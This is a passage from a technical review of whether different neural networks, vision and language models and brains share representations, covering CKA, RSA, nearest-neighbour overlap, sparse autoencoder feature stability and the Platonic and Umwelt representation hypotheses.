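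An invented example shows how ten dimensions can dominate such a score. Suppose two networks each have 512 dimensions, and the variance of each dimension is proportional to 1/rank, so the second dimension has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. If the first dimension has variance 1, the variances add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/512 ≈ 6.82, of which the top ten contribute 2.93. Suppose also that the two networks match exactly in their top ten dimensions, and the other 502 in each are uncorrelated with everything in the other network.

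The networks then share 2% of their dimensions but 43% of their variance. CKA gives an even higher figure, 0.94, because it weights each dimension by the square of its variance. The squares add up to 1.643, of which the top ten contribute 1.550. The same networks could therefore be described as almost identical or almost entirely different, depending on the measure.

Real networks are less tidy, but their universal dimensions do tend to have high variance, as Chen and Bonner acknowledge. They tested whether this explained the link with the brain by controlling for each component's rank. The correlations fell by a third to slightly more than half but remained significant, so variance explains much of the link, but not all of it.

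"Fewer than ten" is therefore the number of dimensions RSA needs, and networks and brains could share far more. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people do share more with each other. After aligning different people's brain activity, the researchers found a shared code in which visual information is spread over thousands of dimensions instead of concentrated in the most prominent few. They argue that methods focused on the prominent dimensions have missed most of the information about what a person is seeing.

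### What linear prediction misses

Linear prediction can miss information that two networks share. In the earlier example where Bob stores W as two bits, W would score 0. Weakly encoded information is also easy to miss. The networks in the first set have about 1,830 dimensions each, so the regression has more inputs than training photographs.

Using principal components can also distort the count. Suppose a network has one direction that all the others share and one private direction. If the two have equal variance, the method may return two equal mixtures of them. Other networks will predict each mixture with a correlation of 0.71, and the count will show two partly shared dimensions instead of one shared and one private. Chen and Bonner found many dimensions with intermediate scores, and they leave open whether other coordinates would reveal more universality.

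In other ways the method overestimates how much the networks share. Regression can rescale activations, so a dimension counts as shared even if it has a much larger effect on one network's representation than on the other's. In the earlier example of the black and white dogs and cats, every dimension would score 1, although the two models differ in which animals they represent as most alike. The regression also doesn't show whether the second network uses the information.

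Chen and Bonner repeated the analysis without the flexibility of regression, matching each dimension to the single best activation in the other network. Much the same dimensions scored high and low as before, so regression probably didn't create the core, though this doesn't show how large the core is.

### Universal and model-specific halves

Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions (lists of non-negative weights) of 162 vision models one to one. This is stricter than Chen and Bonner's regression, and the scores are lower, ranging from almost 0 to 0.54 across 8,100 dimensions. Repeated decompositions of the same model typically agreed at only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of the achievable score.

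The score is an average over models, so 0.54 could mean a fairly good match in every model or an excellent match in about half of them. A core concept would be one that every model represents a little differently in the first case, and one that only some models have in the second.

Mahner and colleagues then split each model's 50 dimensions at the median universality score into a universal half and a model-specific half, and tested each separately. The universal half better predicted recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. It also better predicted which of three photographs a person would choose as the odd one out. Predictions from the universal half matched the person's choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the model-specific half and 33% for guessing.

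The universal half is closer to human judgement, but neither half is very close, and the model-specific half still does somewhat better than chance. The split can't measure the size of the core, because it is made at the median and so counts half the dimensions as universal however much the models share.

Mahner and colleagues also found that the model-specific dimensions in the periphery contributed about as much to the representation as the universal ones. They removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). In Chen and Bonner's result, by contrast, the universal dimensions were mostly the largest. The difference is probably due to the method, since principal components pack as much variance as possible into the first few dimensions and non-negative dimensions do not.

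The photographs may favour human concepts, because they show kinds of object that people have names for. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, 78% of the variation was between kinds of object. In the least universal tenth, 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object. Mahner and colleagues got a similar ranking of models when they used photographs of objects in cluttered rooms, but they caution that both the models and the images reflect what people find useful.

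### Two dictionaries for one network

Many researchers who study language models now count features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers hope each corresponds to one concept. If a dictionary were a faithful list of a network's concepts, we could compare two networks by comparing their dictionaries.

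In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on a single network, using the same data in the same order, so that they differed only in their random starting weights. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the network's activations. They paired features one to one across autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both directions. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. With a dictionary of 131,000 on the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Even when nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given one appeared in no other.

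Both dictionaries describe the same network, so this disagreement comes from the autoencoders. If autoencoders trained on two different language models shared 40% of their features, that would not show that the models differ in the other 60%, because two autoencoders trained on the same model might share no more. A fair comparison would subtract the disagreement within each model from the disagreement between models.

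The amount of disagreement also depends on settings unrelated to the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared several designs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
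|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The designs differ in how they keep most features inactive. TopK, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active. The range can be much wider than in this table. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on another small Pythia model and measured the share of features that reappeared in all three runs. The share was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most of the dictionary was hardly ever active, but even among regularly active features only about 16% were stable.

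Training on more data makes autoencoders agree on more features, even when they already rebuild the network's activations well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens already rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. Many different dictionaries can therefore describe the same activations about equally well. More data does not remove the disagreement entirely, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

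### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that the unstable features are just noise, which would suit the core-and-periphery reading. Removing unstable features barely affected how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

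This resembles the vision models, whose interpretable model-specific dimensions also tended to be superficial. But every feature in the GPT-2 experiment came from the same layer of the same network. The periphery could therefore be superficial partly because of the decomposition, which might also produce part of what looks specific to a vision model. Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared features with clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

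Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same subspace, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane was there in every dataset.

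In GPT-2, the directions spanned by one run's unstable features also describe those of other runs well. This is partly expected, because the unstable features fill about 60% of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large must overlap substantially. In a more specific test, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one run worked almost as well in another, so these features do favour a particular region. The proposal is plausible for many unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them.

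The stable features, by contrast, seem to be the same each time. Lim and colleagues found that matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, so stability depends on what the network learned in training.

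### Comparing dictionaries across language models

If dictionaries differ in their features but agree on subspaces, the same might hold between models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different language models by how similarly they responded to text, then checked whether the pairs were arranged the same way in both dictionaries. If the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one, they should be close together in the other. They found high similarity between the middle layers of several models, well above that of random pairings.

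However, this result covers only selected features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest responses had no word in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. They did this because a feature with no real counterpart would add only noise. But the filtering removes much of what would make up a periphery, so the result describes how the core is arranged, not how large it is.

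Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start, as *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Most of its features were active about equally often in all four models.

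The 80.3% is less informative than it looks, because each model has its own encoder and decoder, so four unrelated dictionaries that happened to use the same numbering could score as high. The features' similar responses are better evidence. When each model selected its features alone, the correlation between models was 1.8 times as high as for separately trained dictionaries that the researchers matched afterwards. Features selected for one model could also reconstruct about 75% of the variance in another's activations, although the second model also influenced which features were used. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly rewards some of this agreement. Crosscoders, an earlier kind of joint dictionary, have the same problem.

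*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which all the models share one dictionary, and each has only its own adapter to translate its activations into a common space. A single autoencoder trained in that space was 93.8% to 98.8% as useful as separate ones, measured by how well each model could still predict text from the rebuilt activations. Most of what these models need for prediction therefore fits into one common set of features. If researchers instead trained a dictionary for each model and matched the features one to one, the models would probably share only a minority of them, since this often happens even with two dictionaries for a single model.

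## Does the agreement between models stop at coarse structure?

Two models can share every feature and still differ in which photographs they represent as most alike, as with the black and white dogs and cats. Counting shared features therefore doesn't show whether models agree only on broad categories or also on the details within them. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing vision models with language models. Some conclude that the models share broad categories, while others conclude that they share each input's nearest neighbours, and much of this difference comes from how the researchers measured agreement.

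### The Platonic experiment

The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that capable models will converge on a shared representation of reality even if they learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues tested this by giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. If both kinds of model represent scenes the same way, images that are close together in a vision model should have captions that are close together in a language model.

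They measured this with mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of image–caption pairs, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of k items closest to item i in models A and B. Huh and colleagues set k to 10, so two unrelated models would score 10/1,023 on average, or just under 0.01.

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so the study compared every vision layer with every language layer and kept the highest overlap. Overlap was higher for language models that predicted text better, reaching the 0.16 mentioned earlier. At that score, the best pair of models shared on average fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours, though still about sixteen times the chance level.

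The theoretical argument for the hypothesis implies far more agreement than that. Huh and colleagues imagine a world of discrete events, each recorded without loss as both an image and text. They consider models that learn to tell events that occur close together from events picked at random. In such a model, the dot product of two events' vectors equals, apart from a constant, the events' pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the events occur together than they would if independent. This quantity is the same for images and text because both record the same events. Ideal vision and language models would therefore have the same dot products, and so the same distances, for every pair of events.

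Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. More detailed captions gave higher overlap in their experiments.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses neighbour overlap to compare models, a measure chosen after CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. It argues that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable, but the evidence covers only each item's ten nearest neighbours, while the hypothesis is about the whole representation.

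### Measures that use every pair

RSA and CKA take all pairs of items into account. Let d_A(i, j) be the distance between items i and j in model A. Let K_A(i, j) be the dot product of their vectors after subtracting the model's average vector from each. Then:

RSA = rank correlation of d_A(i, j) with d_B(i, j), over all pairs i < j

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √( Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ K_B(i, j)² )

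*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) rewrites CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each model, with each pair's agreement weighted by the product of the two components' variances. RSA has no such weighting. It counts the distance rank of every pair of inputs equally, and components with little variance often determine which of two nearly equal distances is longer.

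### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, as Gröger and colleagues pointed out. One reason is that CKA between unrelated representations isn't zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives its average under random pairing as D/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and both models effectively spread their variance over D dimensions. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would have an average CKA of about 0.10 if D is 100 and 0.39 if D is 400. The chance level of neighbour overlap, with k neighbours per item, is k/(n − 1) regardless of model size.

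Depth also inflates scores. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many chance scores tends to exceed the highest of a few.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each went with a random image, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search over layers. They did this many times to find a threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original score s is below τ.

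Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. However, a version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

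Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. If it is correct, the fine structure belongs to the shared core.

### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test. Ten is about 1% of the set, and in a set this sparse an item's closest neighbour may not be very similar to it. With more items to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with one about the same model of car in any pose.

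One experiment used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA to find neighbours of the original 1,024 items in much larger collections. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap between their single nearest neighbours fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap stayed about the same when the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the collection.

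Likewise, in a collection of a million items, stronger language models no longer had clearly higher overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000. So the agreement that remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues was about neighbourhoods containing roughly 1% of the items. It was also far from complete, since an overlap of 0.135 means the models share only about one neighbour in seven.

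At fixed k, even a small disagreement between two models can make the overlap between their nearest neighbours collapse. Suppose model A places 100 photographs at equal intervals along a line one metre long, and model B shifts each of them at random by up to a centimetre. A photograph's ten nearest neighbours are within five centimetres, so most of them stay the same. With 10,000 photographs on the line, the ten nearest are within half a millimetre, and the same shifts replace nearly all of them. If k is raised from 10 to 1,000, the neighbours are again within five centimetres, and most stay the same.

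Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this. The loss of overlap depends on how many items cross the boundary of the neighbourhood, and the boundary moves inwards as the set grows. They conclude that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other when the neighbours made up the same fraction of the set.

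"Coarse" is a matter of resolution here. Vision and language models agree to some extent about differences above a certain size, and much less about the smaller differences that make up fine detail.

Neighbour overlap can also fall sharply without any change in the agreement between models. Koepke and colleagues added up to eleven generated captions to each image in a set. A caption's nearest neighbours were then often other captions for the same image, while the image's nearest neighbours were still different images. The overlap fell from 0.110 to 0.008, although CKA and RSA hardly changed. Large web collections contain many interchangeable captions, so some of the fall with 15 million items could have the same cause. Measures that don't depend on how crowded the collection is give better evidence about whether models agree on detail.

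### Agreement in three directions

Koepke and colleagues compared representations of images and text using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 500-word descriptions written by another AI model. They rebuilt each model's representation from its largest principal components, adding more in steps and measuring agreement with RSA at each one. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was highest with only three components, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Agreement was also highest with three components for almost all of the twelve language models they tried.

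The later components contain structure that models of the same kind share, but that vision and language models order differently. The distances in each model's first three components had a rank correlation of only about 0.7 with the distances in its full representation, and the correlation rose as more components were added back. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell by at most 0.02 when the later components were included.

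CKA fell by only 0.01 over the same steps. The three largest components contained 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other but accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. As with Chen and Bonner's ten universal dimensions, a few prominent directions can produce a high score even if the models differ in the others.

Theory gives some reason to expect the largest directions to agree best. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study networks that learn to give similar vectors to paired inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. If an image network and a text network learn from pairs that relate the same scenes, their representations are identical up to a rotation under idealised conditions. If the two networks' pairs differ somewhat, the argument suggests that directions much stronger than those below them still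 align, but the weakest directions need not.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different test. It divided items into clusters and found that vision and language models agreed better on the cluster centres than on the points within a cluster.

### Fine structure that models of one kind share

Two vision models or two language models mostly agree about the fine structure, which they wouldn't if it were peculiar to each model. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered the distances between descriptions within each ImageNet class. Models from different families had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. As the collections of images and captions grew, the overlap fell by at most half between models of the same kind, but by a factor of fifty between vision and language models.

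Much of the fine disagreement therefore depends on modality, the kind of data a model takes in, rather than on the individual model. The same structure can belong to the core when we compare language models with each other and to the periphery when we compare them with vision models. Koepke and colleagues liken the two kinds of model to animals whose perceptual worlds, or Umwelten, only partly overlap.

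However, agreement within a modality has limits. The six language models all read the same long descriptions, which left them less room to differ. Vision models agreed less, with an RSA of about 0.95 within a family but 0.82 between families.

The COCO measurements by Shi and colleagues also suggest that part of the fine structure varies between models of the same kind. They estimated how quickly overlap with k = 10 falls as the set grows. From their median rates, one can calculate how much of the original overlap would remain after a 64-fold increase:

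| Models compared | Overlap remaining |
|---|---|
| Copies of one language model with different random seeds | 96% |
| Different vision models | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | 9% |
| Unrelated models | 1.6% |

Different vision models thus lose more than half of their overlap over this range. Some of their disagreement about close neighbours must come from differences in design or training, since they are all given the same images.

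*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compared the similarity scores that models assign to pairs of items. The scores of a vision model and a text model typically differed about three times as much as those of two models of the same modality. But each same-modality pair was a larger and a smaller version of the same design, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of modality.

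### How much of the gap comes from training and captions?

Some of the gap between images and text comes from how language models learn, not from the modality alone. A language model learns to continue a passage, and a passage and its continuation share much that has nothing to do with the scene being described, such as the writer's style. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained a text encoder on pairs of descriptions of the same scene. With 109 million parameters, it scored 0.184 for alignment with DINOv2 on the original Platonic benchmark, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times as large, scored 0.154. But the benchmark still uses ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, so this result doesn't test agreement in finer detail.

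Captions are another source of disagreement, because one person may mention the dog in a scene and another the sofa. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) treats each caption as a noisy observation of the scene. Under this model, the measured CKA is the CKA between the average representations of each scene, multiplied by a reliability factor for each modality. The factors are at most 1, so noise can only lower the score.

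With several captions per scene, one can estimate the factors and correct for them. On a set of video clips, Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, and the predictions were within 0.004 of the measured values on average. The correction also changed which models looked most similar to DINOv2. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had scored higher than every seven-billion-parameter language model, but after the correction it fell behind the Pythia language models on the video clips. It had originally scored higher largely because it represented different captions of the same scene consistently.

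Kutlu's correction applies only to CKA, which depends mainly on the directions with the most variance, so it can't show how much noisy captions lower the measured agreement on finer structure. Koepke and colleagues tested longer descriptions and found that agreement between vision and language models rose with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, agreement measured by RSA reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 83% to 92% when measured by CKA. Missing detail in short captions therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not most of what remains under RSA.

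### Where the disagreement is largest

Some of Koepke and colleagues' figures don't quite fit their description of the result as agreement on the coarse layout and disagreement about the details within each class. They computed RSA separately inside each ImageNet class, so that it reflected only how a model orders photographs of the same kind of thing. By this measure, the agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For the ordering of all distances, it reached only 51% to 58%.

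If models agreed on the classes and differed only in the details within them, the overall RSA score ought to be high, because it depends almost entirely on pairs of photographs from different classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, only about one pair in a thousand shows two photographs of the same class.

The average positions of the classes don't explain the low overall score either. When Koepke and colleagues replaced each class with its average, the RSA between vision and language models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the vision models that agreed least. That is about 84% of the vision models' agreement, a similar percentage to the one within classes.

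Averaging over each class and comparing photographs within a class both miss the relations between individual photographs of different classes. For example, a vision model might place a dog on a beach closer to a boat at sea than to a dog on a sofa, while a language model might do the reverse. These relations don't clearly fit a division into shared classes and private details, because they involve both the class and the individual photograph.

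The percentages need some caution because each is relative to a different ceiling. If vision models agree less with one another within a class than overall, a language model can reach a high percentage of that within-class agreement with a lower score. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that models agree only down to the level of classes.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

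Neighbour overlap and CKA, which gave Gröger and colleagues contrasting results, differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tries to separate these two differences.

The paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, as a global measure that ignores distances. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the overlap is the fraction that appear in both models' trees. After the correction for chance, both tree overlap and neighbour overlap generally increased with capability. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

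The next step also required the distances to agree. After each model's distances were put on a common scale, each shared neighbour or link received the weight exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ), where τ is a tolerance unrelated to the threshold in the earlier correction. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and practically zero when τ is 0.01.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
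|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The trend with capability also became flatter as the tolerance shrank. *What Converges* concludes that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

The last row of the table is less dramatic than it looks, because at that tolerance even a 1% difference reduces the weight to 0.37. Taken at face value, the three rows are what we would expect if the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by 10% to 20%. Differences of that size would fit poorly with a theory that predicts identical distances, but would hardly change which things a model represents as similar.

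The conclusion about global relations is weaker. The minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures whether models agree on each item's single nearest neighbour, which would explain why it rises and falls with neighbour overlap. The models also shared more of the remaining links, which connect separate groups, than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increases with model size.

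They also tested whether the distances differ only because each model uses its own scale. If two models put all distances in the same order but one stretched the long distances more, their neighbours would match perfectly even though their CKA was low. But allowing any stretch that preserves the order explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a linear rescaling did. Vision and language models therefore differ in the order of their distances, as the RSA of 0.55 also indicates.

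### Is the overall arrangement converging?

Shi and colleagues explain much of the dispute by ranking the tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Two models with identical distances must also put those distances in the same order, and two models that order distances the same way must have the same k nearest neighbours for every k. Neither implication holds in reverse. Some tests can't be ranked against each other, since neither the neighbour sets nor the spanning tree determines the other, so the tests form a branching order (a lattice) instead of a single scale.

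The theoretical argument for the Platonic hypothesis predicts that models will agree on the strongest test, identical distances, but the evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest tests. Two studies using different tests can therefore measure the same models correctly and reach opposite conclusions about convergence.

Strength doesn't explain every conflict, though. Shi and colleagues also question whether the correction for chance really removes the convergence in CKA. The correction keeps the highest score across all layers, then compares it with the highest scores from shuffled captions. The threshold from the shuffles turned out to follow the layers with the most effective dimensions, where chance agreement is greatest. If chance agreement in those layers grows faster with model size than the best real score does, the correction can remove or even reverse a trend. For four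 families of language models, they calculated the rank correlation between size and CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the comparison used fixed layers instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction in all four families. A version of CKA whose chance level is zero also showed almost the same trend before and after the correction. Global convergence could therefore have disappeared because of the search over layers.

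This does not settle the question either way. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The trends can also depend on whether extreme activation values are limited before models are compared, as Huh and colleagues had done. When Shi and colleagues omitted this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the CKA trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap, which had survived every earlier correction, changed from 0.84 to −0.92.

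Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to neighbour overlap in the models from the original study, then applied it to 36 newer language models. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average did. It did somewhat better when they measured capability by text prediction or common-sense completion. Greater capability may therefore bring more agreement with vision models only up to a point, or only for some kinds of capability.

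### What "coarse" can mean

Vision and language models agree best on their few largest directions of variation, on the average positions of classes, and on neighbourhoods that contain a fixed share of the items. Researchers have called each of these coarse structure, but they capture different amounts of detail. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a neighbourhood of 1% is as large as ten classes, and agreement at that scale can't show that models distinguish neighbouring classes in the same way. Comparing class averages can test whether they do. Three directions of variation could separate animals from vehicles but would capture little of how a thousand classes relate to each other.

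The border between core and periphery therefore depends on the measure. Vision and language models share nearly as much as two vision models do when measured by CKA, which makes the periphery look small, but little more than half as much when measured by RSA. When the measure is the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items, they share less than 1%, and nearly everything is periphery. The border also depends on which models are compared, since language models share a good deal of fine structure that vision models lack.

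To test the claim that models share coarse structure and differ in detail, researchers would have to state the scale at which agreement should end. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the relevant scale is that of the concepts people use, which vary widely in breadth. Dogs account for more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes, so "dog" is much broader than a neighbourhood of 1%. A single breed is one class in a thousand, so models could agree on neighbourhoods of 1% without sharing the concept of that breed.

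## Are the remaining differences noise, or do they carry meaning?

Each model represents some things outside the shared core, wherever one draws the core's boundary, and the natural latents theorem allows for this. If these differences are accidents of training, the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't need to account for them. But differences that recur whenever someone trains a certain kind of model, or that change what the model does, need an explanation, and one possible explanation is that the models have different concepts.

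### Are all good models alike?

Some researchers think that good trained networks are alike and each poor one fails in its own way, because there are many ways to get something wrong and few ways to get it right. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Anna Karenina scenario, after the happy and unhappy families in Tolstoy's novel, and points out that it can be applied to single dimensions as well as to whole models. On this view, dimensions that capture the structure of the world should recur across models, and unshared dimensions are errors.

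In the exam comparison, though, students with the same textbook will share its mistakes, and one student may solve a problem the other nine cannot. Agreement is a good sign of correctness only if the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for networks trained on similar photographs.

Some evidence supports the view that the remaining differences are noise. Human raters in the study by Mahner and colleagues found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Models whose dimensions were more universal on average also better predicted the macaque recordings (a correlation of 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76). *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports a similar relationship in the extrastriate body area, a part of the human visual cortex that responds to bodies.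 Models that resembled other models more closely also resembled the brain more closely there, across participants.

If unshared dimensions were errors, more accurate models should have fewer of them. Among the 101 models with a score for classifying ImageNet photographs, Mahner and colleagues found practically no correlation between accuracy and universality (−0.04). Universality was also nearly uncorrelated with the number of parameters (0.08 across all 162 models). ImageNet accuracy may be a poor measure of how good a representation is, but anyone who defends the error view on those grounds needs another measure. Resemblance to the brain can't be that measure, because whether good models resemble the brain is part of the dispute.

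A dimension without a visible pattern may still carry meaning. The raters could have missed patterns that people have no word for. The model-specific dimensions also contributed about as much to each model's similarity table as the universal ones did.

### Choosing stimuli on which models disagree

Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of Representation in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the idea by developing a way to find sets of sentences that several language models represent similarly and sets that they represent differently. They did the same with images for vision models. The models' representations matched people's brain responses better on the sets where the models agreed with each other. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that models resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations.

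The poor match on the low-agreement sets is partly arithmetic, because models that disagree with one another can't all match the brain closely. Suppose we compare ten models with a brain by correlating their similarity tables. If the models' tables have an average correlation of 0.2 with one another, their average correlation with the brain can't exceed 0.53, whatever the brain's table looks like. If the models' average correlation with one another is 0.8, the limit rises to 0.91.

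The result for the high-agreement sets is more informative, because ten models could agree with one another and all differ from the brain. On the low-agreement sets, it is more interesting to ask whether one model keeps matching the brain where the others don't. That model would have a feature in common with humans that the other models lack, and an average over models would hide it.

Hosseini, Mick Bonner and Brian Cheung argued for universality in a debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) in August 2025, against Jenelle Feather, Alex Williams and Tal Golan. According to the announcement of CCN's *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025), the hypothesis under discussion is that networks also share with humans whatever they share with each other, and that humans do not share whatever is specific to one network. If both claims are true,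 there is no point in comparing networks to find out which design is most like the brain, though much of the field depends on this method.

The organisers asked whether unshared features reflect a network's architecture, objective or learning rule, and whether such features are necessarily misaligned with the brain. If the second half of the hypothesis is meant as a strict claim, a single unshared feature that reliably matched the brain would refute it. Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions most similar to the brain tend to be universal, which still allows exceptions. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, the model-specific halves predicted human choices slightly better than guessing, but they aren't a clean exception because they include some moderately shared dimensions.

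### Differences as adaptations

Bosch and colleagues propose that many differences between systems are adaptations to the constraints under which the systems develop. They call this the Umwelt representation hypothesis, after the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for an organism's perceptual world. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but it can't see red. A system's constraints include its senses, what it can do, its goals and its resources. For a neural network, they are its architecture, training data and objective. Under this hypothesis, systems represent things alike where their constraints overlap and differently where they don't.

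On this account, there is no single best representation for every system to approach. Sharp vision is useful to some hunters, but processing everything in view as finely as humans process the centre of their gaze would require a brain about ten times larger. An animal that needs to flee from an approaching blur may do better with a coarse, fast system. Similarly, a network that distinguishes dog breeds and one that detects tumours will learn different features without either having a better model of the world.

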